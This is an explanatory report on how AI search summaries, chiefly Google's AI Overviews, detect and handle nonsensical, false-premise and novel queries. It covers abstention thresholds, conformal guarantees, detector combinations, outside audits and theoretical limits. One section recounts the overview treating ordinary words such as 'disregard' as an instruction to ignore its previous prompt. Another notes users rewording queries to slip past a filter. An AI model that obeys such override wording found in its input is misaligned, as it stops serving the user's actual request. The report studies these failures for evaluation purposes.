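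Several studies from 2026 measured this trade-off in systems that use retrieved text. *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER, which has a model reason three times from memory and three times from the retrieved text. Two small classifiers then use the model's hidden states to estimate how likely the memory-based answer and the text-based answer are to be right. SABER gives the answer with the higher estimate, or declines to answer if both estimates are below 0.5. The table compares SABER with two prompts that let the same Llama 3.1 model reply "I don't know".

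| Method | Coverage | Risk | Correct per 1,000 questions | Wrong per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval prompt | 72.9% | 36.4% | 464 | 265 |
| Best prompt for judging sources | 59.8% | 28.8% | 426 | 172 |
| SABER | 65.0% | 16.2% | 545 | 105 |

SABER gave more correct answers than the plain prompt although it answered fewer questions, so part of its advantage must come from choosing better answers, not just from declining bad ones. The study scored a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal as 0, which corresponds to c = 0.5. The score barely changed for thresholds between 0.40 and 0.55, but a search company that considers a bad summary ten times as harmful as a missing one would need a threshold near 0.9.

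*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports how withholding answers affected accuracy on questions with deliberately biased evidence. Its system was right on 52.6% of questions when it answered them all. When it withheld the least confident fifth of its answers, 62.0% of the rest were right, and when it withheld the least confident half, 78.0% were. Withholding by an ordinary relevance score hardly improved accuracy.

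The cost rule depends on the error rate among the answers a stricter threshold would remove, which these averages don't show. Per 1,000 questions, about 170 of the first 200 answers withheld were wrong (85%), as were about 194 of the next 300 (65%). Under the cost rule, the system should keep raising its threshold until the error rate among the next answers it would withhold falls to c.

A strict threshold can also withhold almost every answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a calibrated filter with a confidence threshold of 0.85 released two of 2,000 answers to trivia questions, both correct. On 500 questions from another dataset, it released one answer, which was wrong. With so few answers released, the error rates of 0% and 100% are very weak evidence of how well the filter works.

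Developers can instead train the model itself to decline, but that makes coverage hard to adjust. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained models with three different rewards for declining, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Training a model only for accuracy and applying a separate threshold gave average risks 1.5 to 9.4 points lower than three kinds of abstention training at the same coverage. These tests did not use retrieval. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training that lets a model follow a confidence target stated in its prompt, although it notes that an earlier attempt failed. A separate threshold is simpler for a search company whose mistakes do more harm in some subjects than in others.

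### Guarantees from past queries

A risk-coverage curve describes past queries, but a company may want a promise about future ones. Conformal methods use marked examples to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee, whatever the distribution of the scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a version that removes doubtful claims from an answer:

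1. Collect n calibration queries, score every claim in their answers, and mark each claim true or false.
2. For each query, find the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims.
3. Sort these n thresholds and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate the company will tolerate.

Suppose nine calibration queries need thresholds of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and α is 0.2. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the system uses the eighth-smallest threshold, 0.7. If a tenth query is exchangeable with these nine, meaning that the ten could equally well have come in any order, its unknown threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The new query therefore has at least an 80% chance of needing a threshold of 0.7 or less, in which case the system removes every false claim from the answer.

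*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit the chance that a system both answers and is wrong from guarantees that limit the error rate among its answers. A system that answers only 10% of queries meets a 5% limit of the first kind even if half its answers are wrong. A search company should prefer the second kind, which *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also aims to provide. The claim filter can similarly meet its guarantee by returning an empty answer, which contains no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that strict settings often produced empty or uninformative answers.

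Novel queries may violate the exchangeability assumption behind these guarantees. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all queries. If 1% of queries are novel, such as questions about invented sayings, and the filter leaves a false claim in every answer to them, a 91% success rate on the rest still gives an overall rate just above 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee.

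The other problem is that exchangeability fails when the mix of queries changes, as it did when screenshots led many people to try the question about eating rocks. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calibrated 16 models on multiple-choice questions from one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The method produces a set of candidate answers that should include the correct one 90% of the time. Every model fell well short of 90% on some pairs, and several missed it on more than half, though sometimes only slightly.

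Lin, Li and colleagues improved the results by giving more weight to calibration questions whose embeddings resembled those of the new questions. Their method needs a batch of new questions, but not their answers. A company could collect such a batch once a new kind of query became common, but the method would not help the first person to type an invented saying.

Recalibration also can't make up for missing evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues gave their models enough reference text to answer each question, which a search engine can't do in a data void. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that its method's premise doesn't hold when retrieval fails, and that a stricter threshold alone can't fix an unreliable score.

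### Combining detectors

No single detector covers all five kinds of strange query, so a system would probably use several. Running the fastest ones first saves time, since the small knowledge-base detectors took microseconds and GPT-4o took seconds. In the example with one million queries, a fast detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would pass 20,930 queries, or about 2% of the traffic, to a slower one. But the 50 nonsensical queries that the fast detector missed would never reach the slower one, so a high detection rate matters more in an early stage than a low false-alarm rate.

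Suppose the second detector has the same rates as the first, 95% and 2%, and the system acts only when both flag a query. The result depends heavily on whether the detectors make the same mistakes.

| False alarms of the two detectors | Nonsensical queries flagged by both | Other queries flagged by both | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 903 | 400 | 69% |
| Second repeats 30% of the first's | 903 | 5,994 | 13% |
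| Identical detectors | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |

Real detectors are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Letter-pair counts and perplexity are both sensitive to rare strings, so both might flag "qsymia dosage". A check of the retrieved pages uses different evidence and should clear that query. A developer choosing a second detector should therefore test it on the queries that the first one flagged, because the second detector's AUROC on all queries can be high even if it repeats every false alarm from the first.

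A lightweight first stage can also accept or reject the clear cases and pass on only the doubtful ones. In a citation checker built by Kim and colleagues, a rule-based tool labels each entry as verified, fabricated or uncertain, and GPT-5.1 examines only the uncertain entries, with up to five database lookups. This system caught 97.4% of the fake entries and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the real ones. When GPT-5.1 handled every entry and could call the same tool, it caught 98.0% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 47.0% of the real entries. If 2% of entries were fake, a realistic share, about a third of the staged system's flags would be correct, compared with 4% for the other arrangement.

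The staged result is an upper bound because Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based tool alongside the benchmark. The other system raised false alarms because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. A search system would make the same error with "had the radish" if it treated one failed lookup as proof that the saying is invented.

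A system can combine its detectors' scores instead of running the detectors in sequence. *SURE-RAG* (2026) starts with the estimated probability that the retrieved passages support an answer, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, disagreement or conflict between passages, and missing evidence. The system answers only if its predicted label is "supported" and the resulting score reaches a threshold chosen on separate development data. Fitting the weights on labeled examples lets the system discount redundant signals, which simply adding the scores would not do.

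In the experiments with SABER, replacing hidden states from the query alone with hidden states from the model's reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points overall, and by 13.4 points on a measure restricted to questions where the model's memory and the retrieved text gave different results. The model must write several lines of reasoning before these signals are available, so a search company might reserve them for queries that remain uncertain after checks that need less computation.

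### Choosing what to show

Besides withholding a normal summary, the system can hedge, leave out details or ask a question, which Kalai and colleagues list as other ways to express uncertainty. The decision rule extends to these responses, since the system can estimate the expected loss from each and choose the one with the lowest.

Suppose the detectors estimate a 95% chance that the saying in the query "you can't lick a badger twice meaning" is made up. That figure and the penalties below are hypothetical, with the penalty for showing ordinary links set to 1.

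| Response | Cost if the saying is established | Cost if it is invented | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summary | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary links only | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Clarifying question | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Guess labelled as a guess | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The labelled guess is the best choice here. It also makes false alarms less harmful, because someone who asks about an established saying still gets a plausible meaning, with an unnecessary warning. If links were the only alternative, the system should stop showing normal summaries when the chance that a saying is invented exceeds 10%. With labelled guesses available, it should switch at about 5%. A detector that is too inaccurate to justify withholding summaries may therefore be accurate enough to justify a label. This assumes that readers notice the label, which a company should test before relying on it.

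Correcting the premise is the most helpful response to the question about Einstein's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but a mistaken correction can be worse than no answer. If the system told someone that Linus Pauling never won the chemistry prize, it would replace a true belief with a false one. It should therefore correct a premise only when a source contradicts it, not when the sources fail to mention it.

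Clarifying questions work best when a query has two or more sensible readings. A search engine could ask someone who types "disregard" whether they want a definition or something else, although showing the definition straight away would be faster. When a query has no sensible reading, such as one about the right temperature for folding a promise, a clarifying question would only waste the person's time.

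Showing ordinary links is a safe default when the system can't tell what is wrong, but it doesn't remove a bad source. A person who asked how many rocks to eat would still find the satirical excerpt near the top of the results, though they could see where it came from.

The right choice among these responses depends on the kind of problem the system has found, which can't be determined from a single combined score. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues recommend declining or redirecting queries that a knowledge base can't support, and refusing queries that policy forbids answering. A search system would need finer distinctions, so it should keep the separate results of its wording, premise and page checks even after merging them into one probability.

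## What Google has deployed and what outsiders have measured

Google has announced improvements in detecting false-premise and nonsensical queries. Its announcements don't include detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders have to judge the detectors by how the search engine behaves.

### False premises in 2022

Google's first announcement, in August 2022, concerned featured snippets, as AI Overviews did not yet exist. Its example was the search "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln". The snippet had shown the correct date of Lincoln's assassination, which implied that the cartoon dog was responsible. Google said it had trained its systems to detect such false premises better, and that snippets now appeared 40% less often in these cases.

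That figure is hard to interpret because Google didn't say how often the snippets appeared before. They could have dropped from 500 to 300 of every 1,000 false-premise queries, or from 50 to 30. Google also didn't say how many queries it tested or how it decided which ones had a false premise.

The missing false-alarm rate matters even more, because removing 40% of all snippets at random would also remove about 40% of those on false-premise queries. Google's system presumably did better than that, but we can't tell how much better without knowing how many good snippets it removed.

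Reports also differ on what searchers saw afterwards. Google's post describes false premises as cases where a snippet isn't helpful, which suggests that the system withholds it. Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM* reported instead that Google would ignore the Snoopy part and show accurate information about the rest. That would not fix most of the problem, since the original snippet already had the right date. Google's wording is the better guide.

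### Nonsensical queries in 2024 and 2025

After the rocks answer in May 2024, Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements to AI Overviews. These included better detection of "nonsensical queries that shouldn't show an AI Overview", less use of satire, and less use of forum posts and similar material where it could mislead. Google also restricted when overviews appear for queries where they had been less helpful. It said it looks for changes that help with broad sets of queries, including new ones, rather than fixing queries one by one.

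The post gives no figures for these changes. It includes two general claims about quality, but neither reveals much about strange queries.

Google has said that AI Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets, but it gave no accuracy figure for either feature and did not describe its test. Even an exact figure would not have helped much in judging how overviews handle nonsensical queries. If one query in 1,000 is nonsensical, a system that mishandled all of them would lose only a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy.

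The other is that Google found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. This figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so an invented meaning for a saying would not normally count. It is also based on unique queries, so a bad overview counts once, however many people saw it.

In March 2025, Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) acknowledged that "uncommon or nonsensical searches" can run into data voids, and said the company had released improvements to limit overviews for such searches. A month later, people were making up idioms and sharing the overviews that explained them.

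The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that the detector was useless. People shared the phrases that got a funny explanation, and nobody counted the phrases that got no overview.

Google replied to Android Authority that when people enter nonsensical or false-premise searches, overviews sometimes appear "in an effort to provide helpful context". A year earlier, it had said that nonsensical queries shouldn't get an overview. An outsider who sees an overview for an invented saying therefore can't tell whether Google's system failed to detect that the saying was invented or detected it and answered anyway. Google also said that it constantly refines the confidence cutoff for showing an overview, so a test may be out of date within months.

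### Ordinary words treated as messages

The faults that drew attention in May and June 2026 were different because the queries were ordinary. When people searched for "disregard" in May, the overview replied that it would ignore the previous prompt and start fresh. Android Authority found similar trouble with "start", "finished" and "forget", and adding the word "definition" didn't seem to help. Google told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the Search changes it had just announced at its I/O conference.

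Google's first visible response covered only one word. techyes' *Google ai overviews search disregard* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, reports that Google stopped showing an overview for "disregard" that day, while "ignore" and "skip" still got broken replies. Blocking one word is a reasonable stopgap, but Google had said in 2024 that it doesn't rely on such single-query fixes.

The reply to "skip" suggested that the user's message was "just a test or a typo". This is a false alarm, since "skip" is a common English word.

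In June, the problem spread to phrases. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, describes a Reddit user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got an overview replying that "the feeling is mutual". Mehta got similar replies to the same phrase. Other affectionate phrases produced a mix of endearments and normal explanations, with endearments more common for generic phrases than for specific sayings. The overview pushed ordinary results explaining the phrase further down the page. Google had not yet released the fix it promised in May.

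In these cases, the model seems to have treated the query as a conversational message instead of something to look up. Comparing the draft with the retrieved pages would probably catch the error, since no page about the phrase "you mean a lot to me" supports the claim that the feeling is mutual.

The system did better in October. When Schwartz typed random characters, the overview suggested they were a typo or "random keyboard input". The page also displayed the fishing figure Google uses when a search has no results. Schwartz believes Google had been doing this for some time.

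Here the system detected the noise and flagged it in an overview instead of withholding one. An audit that only recorded whether an overview appeared would wrongly count this as a missed detection, while one that searched for the word "typo" would count the reply to "skip" as a success. To measure detection from outside, someone therefore has to read each overview and judge whether it suits the query.

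### How often overviews appear

Most outside studies have measured how often overviews appear, which is a simpler question. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used a month of browsing records from 900 US adults. The researchers collected the results pages in April 2025, after the searches, so some users may have seen something different. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran 11,500 queries from nine sets, plus separate sets of trending and political queries. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 to separate changes in Google's system from changes in what people ask.

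| Study | Queries | Date of searches | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Trending | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Searches by 900 US adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Sample of real users' queries | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Aral and colleagues | Mixed sets, US results | 2024 | 42% |
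| Aral and colleagues | Same sets, US results | 2025 | 67% |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of queries. But Aral and colleagues used the same queries in both years, so the increase they found must come from Google. It was largest for queries about Covid, where the share with an overview rose from 1% to 66% worldwide. Google can evidently turn overviews on or off for a whole subject.

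Longer queries get overviews more often. Xu and colleagues found them on 58.1% of queries with six or more words, but only 3.4% of two-word queries. Unfortunately, strange queries such as false-premise questions and invented sayings tend to be long. Overviews also appeared more often on questions starting with "how" (84.3%) than on those starting with "did" (39.8%).

Xu and colleagues found a gap of 55 percentage points between how often Overviews appeared for questions and for other queries. Most of that gap probably reflects what people ask about in questions, not the question form. Grossman and colleagues ran 1,000 real questions both as written and as lists of keywords, for example "first cell phone call" instead of "when was the first cell phone call made". Overviews appeared for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions, a gap of only about 10 points.

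Google says it aims not to show overviews for hard news. Consistent with this, Grossman and colleagues found overviews on 4.8% of queries that had started trending in the previous five days, compared with 12.7% of older ones. They suggest the lower rate could be a safeguard for topics on which sources don't yet agree.

Google's safeguards failed at least once, in December 2025. Hours before a boxing match, the overview for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" named Paul the winner. The question assumed that the fight had already happened. The overview cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won. Google had announced measures against false premises in 2022 and against satire in 2024, but neither prevented this error.

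A single search is also weak evidence of how the system treats a query. Grossman and colleagues scored the similarity of the sources that overviews cited from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical lists and agreement near the top counts most. Two runs of the same query scored 0.69 on average, and the score fell to 0.49 after trivial edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's". Ordinary search results were more stable, scoring 0.86 for repeated queries and 0.74 for edited ones. When the sources changed more, the text of the overview usually did too. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* also reports that Google's AI features answered the same question differently from one search to the next. A fair test of a strange query should repeat it several times with small changes in wording.

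### Whether the cited pages support the claims

The 11.0% figure for unsupported claims comes from the most detailed of these studies. Xu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, check each claim against the full text of the cited pages. People who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of the overviews and fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%.

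The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11.0%, because the researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather overviews also looked worse than they were, because forecasts had often changed by the time the crawler reached the page.

Xu and colleagues report that the quality of the sources is largely independent of how well they support the claims, but they give no correlation in the main text. The finding is plausible, because a claim can match a bad page perfectly, as the rocks answer did. If it is right, choosing better sources will not be enough to stop unsupported claims.

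The study's sample can't show how Google handles rare queries. It consists of searches that Google Trends listed as popular or rapidly growing, and 51% of them were about sports. A saying that one person just invented would not appear on such a list, and the rocks question could have appeared only after the screenshots made it famous. The 11.0% could be too low for rare queries, because fewer good pages exist to support an answer, or too high if Google withholds most doubtful overviews. The study therefore can't confirm or refute what Google has said about nonsensical queries.

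The AI company Oumi ran another test for the New York Times, using questions closer to rare queries. They came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi examined 4,326 searches and found the overviews correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

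Support from the cited sources was much worse. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported. About a third of all claims had no support, roughly three times the rate Xu and colleagues found. The harder questions may explain some of the difference. Oumi's test was also stricter because it checked claims against the linked passages, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages.

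On 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, the newer model gave more correct answers (94% against 89%) but fewer that were both correct and fully supported (38% against 52%). One possible reason is that the newer model fills in more from memory.

A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", according to Search Engine Land, and the company objected that the questions don't reflect what people search for. This is a fair objection to using 91% as an estimate of everyday accuracy, but it is weaker for rare queries, where obscure questions are what matter.

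The study has a bigger problem for judging a detector, which is that it would not have recorded Google sensibly withholding an overview. When no overview appeared, Oumi's program waited a minute and searched again, up to several times. Every SimpleQA question also has a known answer, so the test included no questions with false premises.

It did find an example of the opposite error. For a query about whether the Classical Music Hall of Fame had inducted the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, the overview found no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own site. A premise checker makes a similar mistake when it fails to find a fact and treats it as false.

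Few readers are likely to catch errors like these. In the study by Chapekis and colleagues, people clicked a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview.

### ChatGPT, Perplexity and Bing

There is less evidence about other AI search products, and most of it concerns how well they cite real material. Aral and colleagues recount a test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which ChatGPT Search had to identify the sources of quotations and was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. In a 2025 follow-up, AI search engines cited incorrect news sources 60% of the time, and Grok did worst, at 94%. The systems were often overconfident in these tests, but the tests used real articles and so don't show how the systems respond to nonsense.

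Aral and colleagues also mention a case similar to the badger saying. When researchers asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which doesn't exist, Perplexity and the Arc search engine described it confidently and supplied bogus references. The problem is therefore not unique to Google, but one example isn't enough to tell how common it is elsewhere.

In a larger comparison of how cautiously the systems write, *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through GPT-4o mini, with and without web search, and through Google and Perplexity. Tentative words such as "maybe" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o mini's text without search, 1.5% of its text with search, and 1.0% of the text in Google's AI Overviews.

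Huang and colleagues found that search reduces hedging. They also conclude that it preserves the language of confidence, but in their figures words expressing certainty fell too, from 1.0% of the text to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in AI Overviews. The summaries seem to have become plainer rather than more assertive. Some loss of hedging is also reasonable when a model has good pages to draw on. The study did not test whether a system hedges more when the query makes no sense, which would be more useful to know for detection.

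There is even less evidence on Bing. Huang and colleagues cite Li and Sinnamon's 2024 audit of ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity, but it examined bias in sentiment and choice of sources.

Researchers could compare these products directly without access to their internals. They could pair a few hundred invented sayings with real but obscure ones, do the same with false and true premises, and run each query several times on every search engine. People would then classify each response as a normal summary, a correction, a labelled guess or no summary. The invented sayings and false premises would give each product's detection rate, and their real counterparts would give the false-alarm rate, which Google has never published.

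## What no detector can guarantee

A comparison like this would give detection and false-alarm rates for the queries in the test, but not for kinds of queries that nobody thought to include. Part of this gap is unavoidable. Researchers have proved that a detector trained only on familiar examples can't be reliable against every kind of unfamiliar one unless its developer can assume something about the unfamiliar ones.

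### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a developer trains a detector to accept established sayings and flag invented ones, using a list of established sayings such as "kick the bucket" and "spill the beans". Someone then searches for "had the radish", which isn't on the list.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Training list | The same | The same |
| "had the radish" | Some Vermonters say it | A cartoonist made it up |
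| Correct verdict | Accept | Flag |

The detector has learned from the same list in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it accepts the phrase, it is wrong in world B, and if it flags the phrase, it is wrong in world A. Choosing at random doesn't solve this. If the detector flags the phrase with probability q, its chance of error is q in world A and 1 − q in world B, so at least one of the two is 50% or more. A larger model trained on the same list would have the same problem. Only further information, such as a page about Vermont dialect, could show which world the detector is in.

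One error like this hardly matters, but a search engine receives a huge number of unlisted queries. To guarantee safety, the detector would have to flag all of them, including the many harmless ones among the 15% of searches that are new each day.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves theorems about this kind of problem. It calls detection learnable if, in every situation under consideration, some training method can get as close as we like to the lowest error rate its type of detector can achieve, given enough familiar examples. Detection is generally not learnable when the same input can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source. The best verdict on such an input depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the training data don't show.

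Detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. The theorem for this case has four conditions:

- The training data contain only familiar examples.
- The unfamiliar inputs could be anything outside the familiar ones.
- The type of detector has limited flexibility, as neural networks of a fixed size generally do.
- Detectors of this type can flag any given input, and there is no limit on how many inputs they can accept.

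*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come from choosing a bad threshold.

Unlimited flexibility doesn't solve the problem either, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can keep its expected error rate below α(1 − α) in every possible world. When α is 10%, this limit is 9%. Accepting every input gives an error rate of 10%, so no method can guarantee an improvement of more than one percentage point.

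The proof uses numbers between 0 and 1. Every unfamiliar input is the same number, which never occurs among the familiar inputs. However many familiar numbers a method is given, it can't identify which of the infinitely many others is the unfamiliar one. The equivalent in search is a single made-up saying that everyone starts typing in the same week.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

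Both groups also found assumptions under which detection is learnable. The table lists the main ones, with a judgement of how well each fits search queries.

| Assumption | Why it helps | Fit with search |
|---|---|---|
| The number of possible inputs is finite | A sufficiently flexible detector can memorise the familiar ones | True of short queries, but there are far too many |
| A known gap separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones | The detector can accept everything within that distance of a known example | Plausible for keyboard noise, but not for false premises |
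| The density of either kind of input changes only gradually from place to place | Nearby examples are informative | Doubtful, since one word can make a premise false |
| The two kinds together cover the space fairly evenly, and some detector of the chosen type makes no errors | A region without familiar examples must be unfamiliar | Unlikely, since people never type most possible strings |
| Only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible, and for each of them one detector is nearly the best against every unfamiliar kind | The developer only has to work out which distribution applies | Nobody could check this for the open web |

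A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token queries. A detector that memorised the familiar ones would amount to a log lookup and would raise many false alarms.

The gap assumption leads to a method much like the ε-ball rule. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, as embeddings scaled to the same length do, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. But the gap assumption fails for questions with false premises, such as the one about Einstein's chemistry prize.

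These theorems are about the worst case, so they don't show that detectors are useless. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data have convenient properties, as random characters probably do. But a detector that works well on one kind of query may not work on another. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

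### Unusual features and uncertain labels

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether a classifier is unsure which label to choose.

One experiment shows the problem with features. A classifier was trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, and was then tested on pictures of dogs. A classifier can tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537.

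A detector could do better by using only the most informative features. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures to choose these features, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features that worked well for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, and a developer doesn't know in advance which set will come next.

A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. The classifier can be unsure about a familiar picture that shows several objects, because several labels may be correct. The AUROC for separating such pictures from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. The classifier can also label unfamiliar pictures confidently. Across 14 models, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

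The same thing happened with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which treated more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets as familiar. Part of this apparent failure may be harmless. One of the datasets, SNLI, poses the same task with the same three possible answers, so the model may have judged many of its examples correctly.

Probability under a model of familiar data isn't enough either. In one of their examples, familiar inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. If the standard deviation is 1, the inputs 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the familiar curve. But if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, there is an 88% chance that 2 is unfamiliar and only a 0.2% chance that −2 is. The formula is:

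P(unfamiliar | x) = π · p_out(x) / [π · p_out(x) + (1 − π) · p_in(x)]

Here π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, and p_in and p_out are the two curves. A developer can estimate p_in from familiar examples, but not p_out or π.

Li and colleagues want future methods to estimate this probability directly. That would be the right aim for detecting a change of distribution, but a search company needs to know whether its AI summary will mishandle a query.

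### A perfect novelty detector

Suppose a detector recognises every unusual query without a single mistake. The numbers below are invented.

| | Handled well | Handled badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual queries | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar queries | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

Unusual queries are mishandled four times as often as familiar ones (20% against 5%), so the detector's flags are informative. But it catches only 20 of the 65 mishandled queries (31%) and wrongly flags 80 of the 935 good ones (9%). Its AUROC is 1 for detecting unusual queries and 0.61 for detecting mishandled ones. Because it already recognises unusual queries perfectly, any improvement has to come from measuring something else.

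Now suppose the company installs a better language model that correctly handles 15 of the 20 unusual queries that the old one mishandled. Both kinds of query then go wrong 5% of the time. The detector still recognises unusual queries perfectly, but its AUROC for mishandled queries falls to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They simulated perfect novelty detectors using the true labels, then counted how many of the classifiers' errors the detectors caught. When the unfamiliar pictures belonged to new categories, every flag was correct, because the right label wasn't among the classifier's options. Even so, the detectors missed more than 7% of errors in most of the tests.

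Perfect detectors did worse when the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of familiar ones. One classifier still labelled 80% of pictures correctly after a moderate increase in brightness, so rejecting all the brightened pictures would have discarded four correct labels for every wrong one. Search is more like this than the case with new categories, since a system can often answer an unusual query.

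Errors on familiar material are also common in language models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that required choosing between two scientists. For 76% of the questions, one version of Claude gave both relevant facts correctly when asked about each separately. It still got 19% of those questions wrong, and these wrong answers made up 61% of its errors.

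### A moving target

Changes to the web, like changes of model, can make a detector out of date, sometimes within days. Belshaw's *You can't lick a badger twice* quotes an article's claim that probably nobody had uttered the badger sentence before the week it went viral. When Zwicky looked up "a loose dog won't surf", the overview cited a WIRED article that was only three days old. By then, a detector that looked for pages containing the phrase would have found one. The right answer had also changed, from "there is no record of this saying" to "WIRED used this as an example of an invented saying".

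A test set therefore becomes outdated. If a company labels a phrase as undocumented in early April and still uses that label in May, it may penalise a detector for a correct decision, because the phrase may have been documented since. Publishing the test set can have the same effect, because the invented phrases then appear on a web page.

People also write queries to cause errors, as they did when they added "meaning" to invented sayings. When a company blocks one wording, they can try another. One of Zwicky's readers typed the invented phrase "You can't get a song out of Mitzi" followed by "meaning" and got no overview. Google's menu suggested adding "origin", and that query produced an overview that traced the saying to the supposed meaning of the name Mitzi, "sea of bitterness".

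When the reader tried again with one word changed, the overview gave a somewhat different meaning and called the phrase "a common idiom". The new word may have avoided a filter, or the system may have behaved differently from one search to the next. Deliberate attacks can do much more damage. For example, the vaccine chatbot's detectors became less accurate on real hostile queries.

### From one collection of nonsense to the next

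A detector can do well on a test by learning a peculiarity of the test data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They used the RAGTruth dataset to examine detectors that find unsupported answers from a model's internal signals. The dataset covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Llama 2's answers contained unsupported material in 86% of the structured-data cases, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries.

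ReDeEP, a leading detector, had an AUROC of 0.733 on the whole dataset, while a rule that flagged every structured-data prompt scored 0.712. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP on each task separately, its AUROC fell to between 0.395 and 0.636. Much of its apparent success could therefore have come from recognising the task. They also tuned or trained five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where all five scored between 0.48 and 0.56, close to guessing.

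A set of nonsense queries can contain a similar shortcut. If all the invented sayings in a test end in "meaning" and none of the ordinary queries do, a rule that flags that word gets an AUROC of 1. But that rule would wrongly flag "photosynthesis meaning" and miss the question about folding a promise.

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) also reports that a trained probe became much less accurate on other datasets. The difference-of-means probe trained on trivia did better, at least on other factual questions. Because some probes transfer better than others, a developer has to test a probe on other datasets, and should also check whether a simple rule, such as flagging one word, works just as well.

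### What the remedies buy

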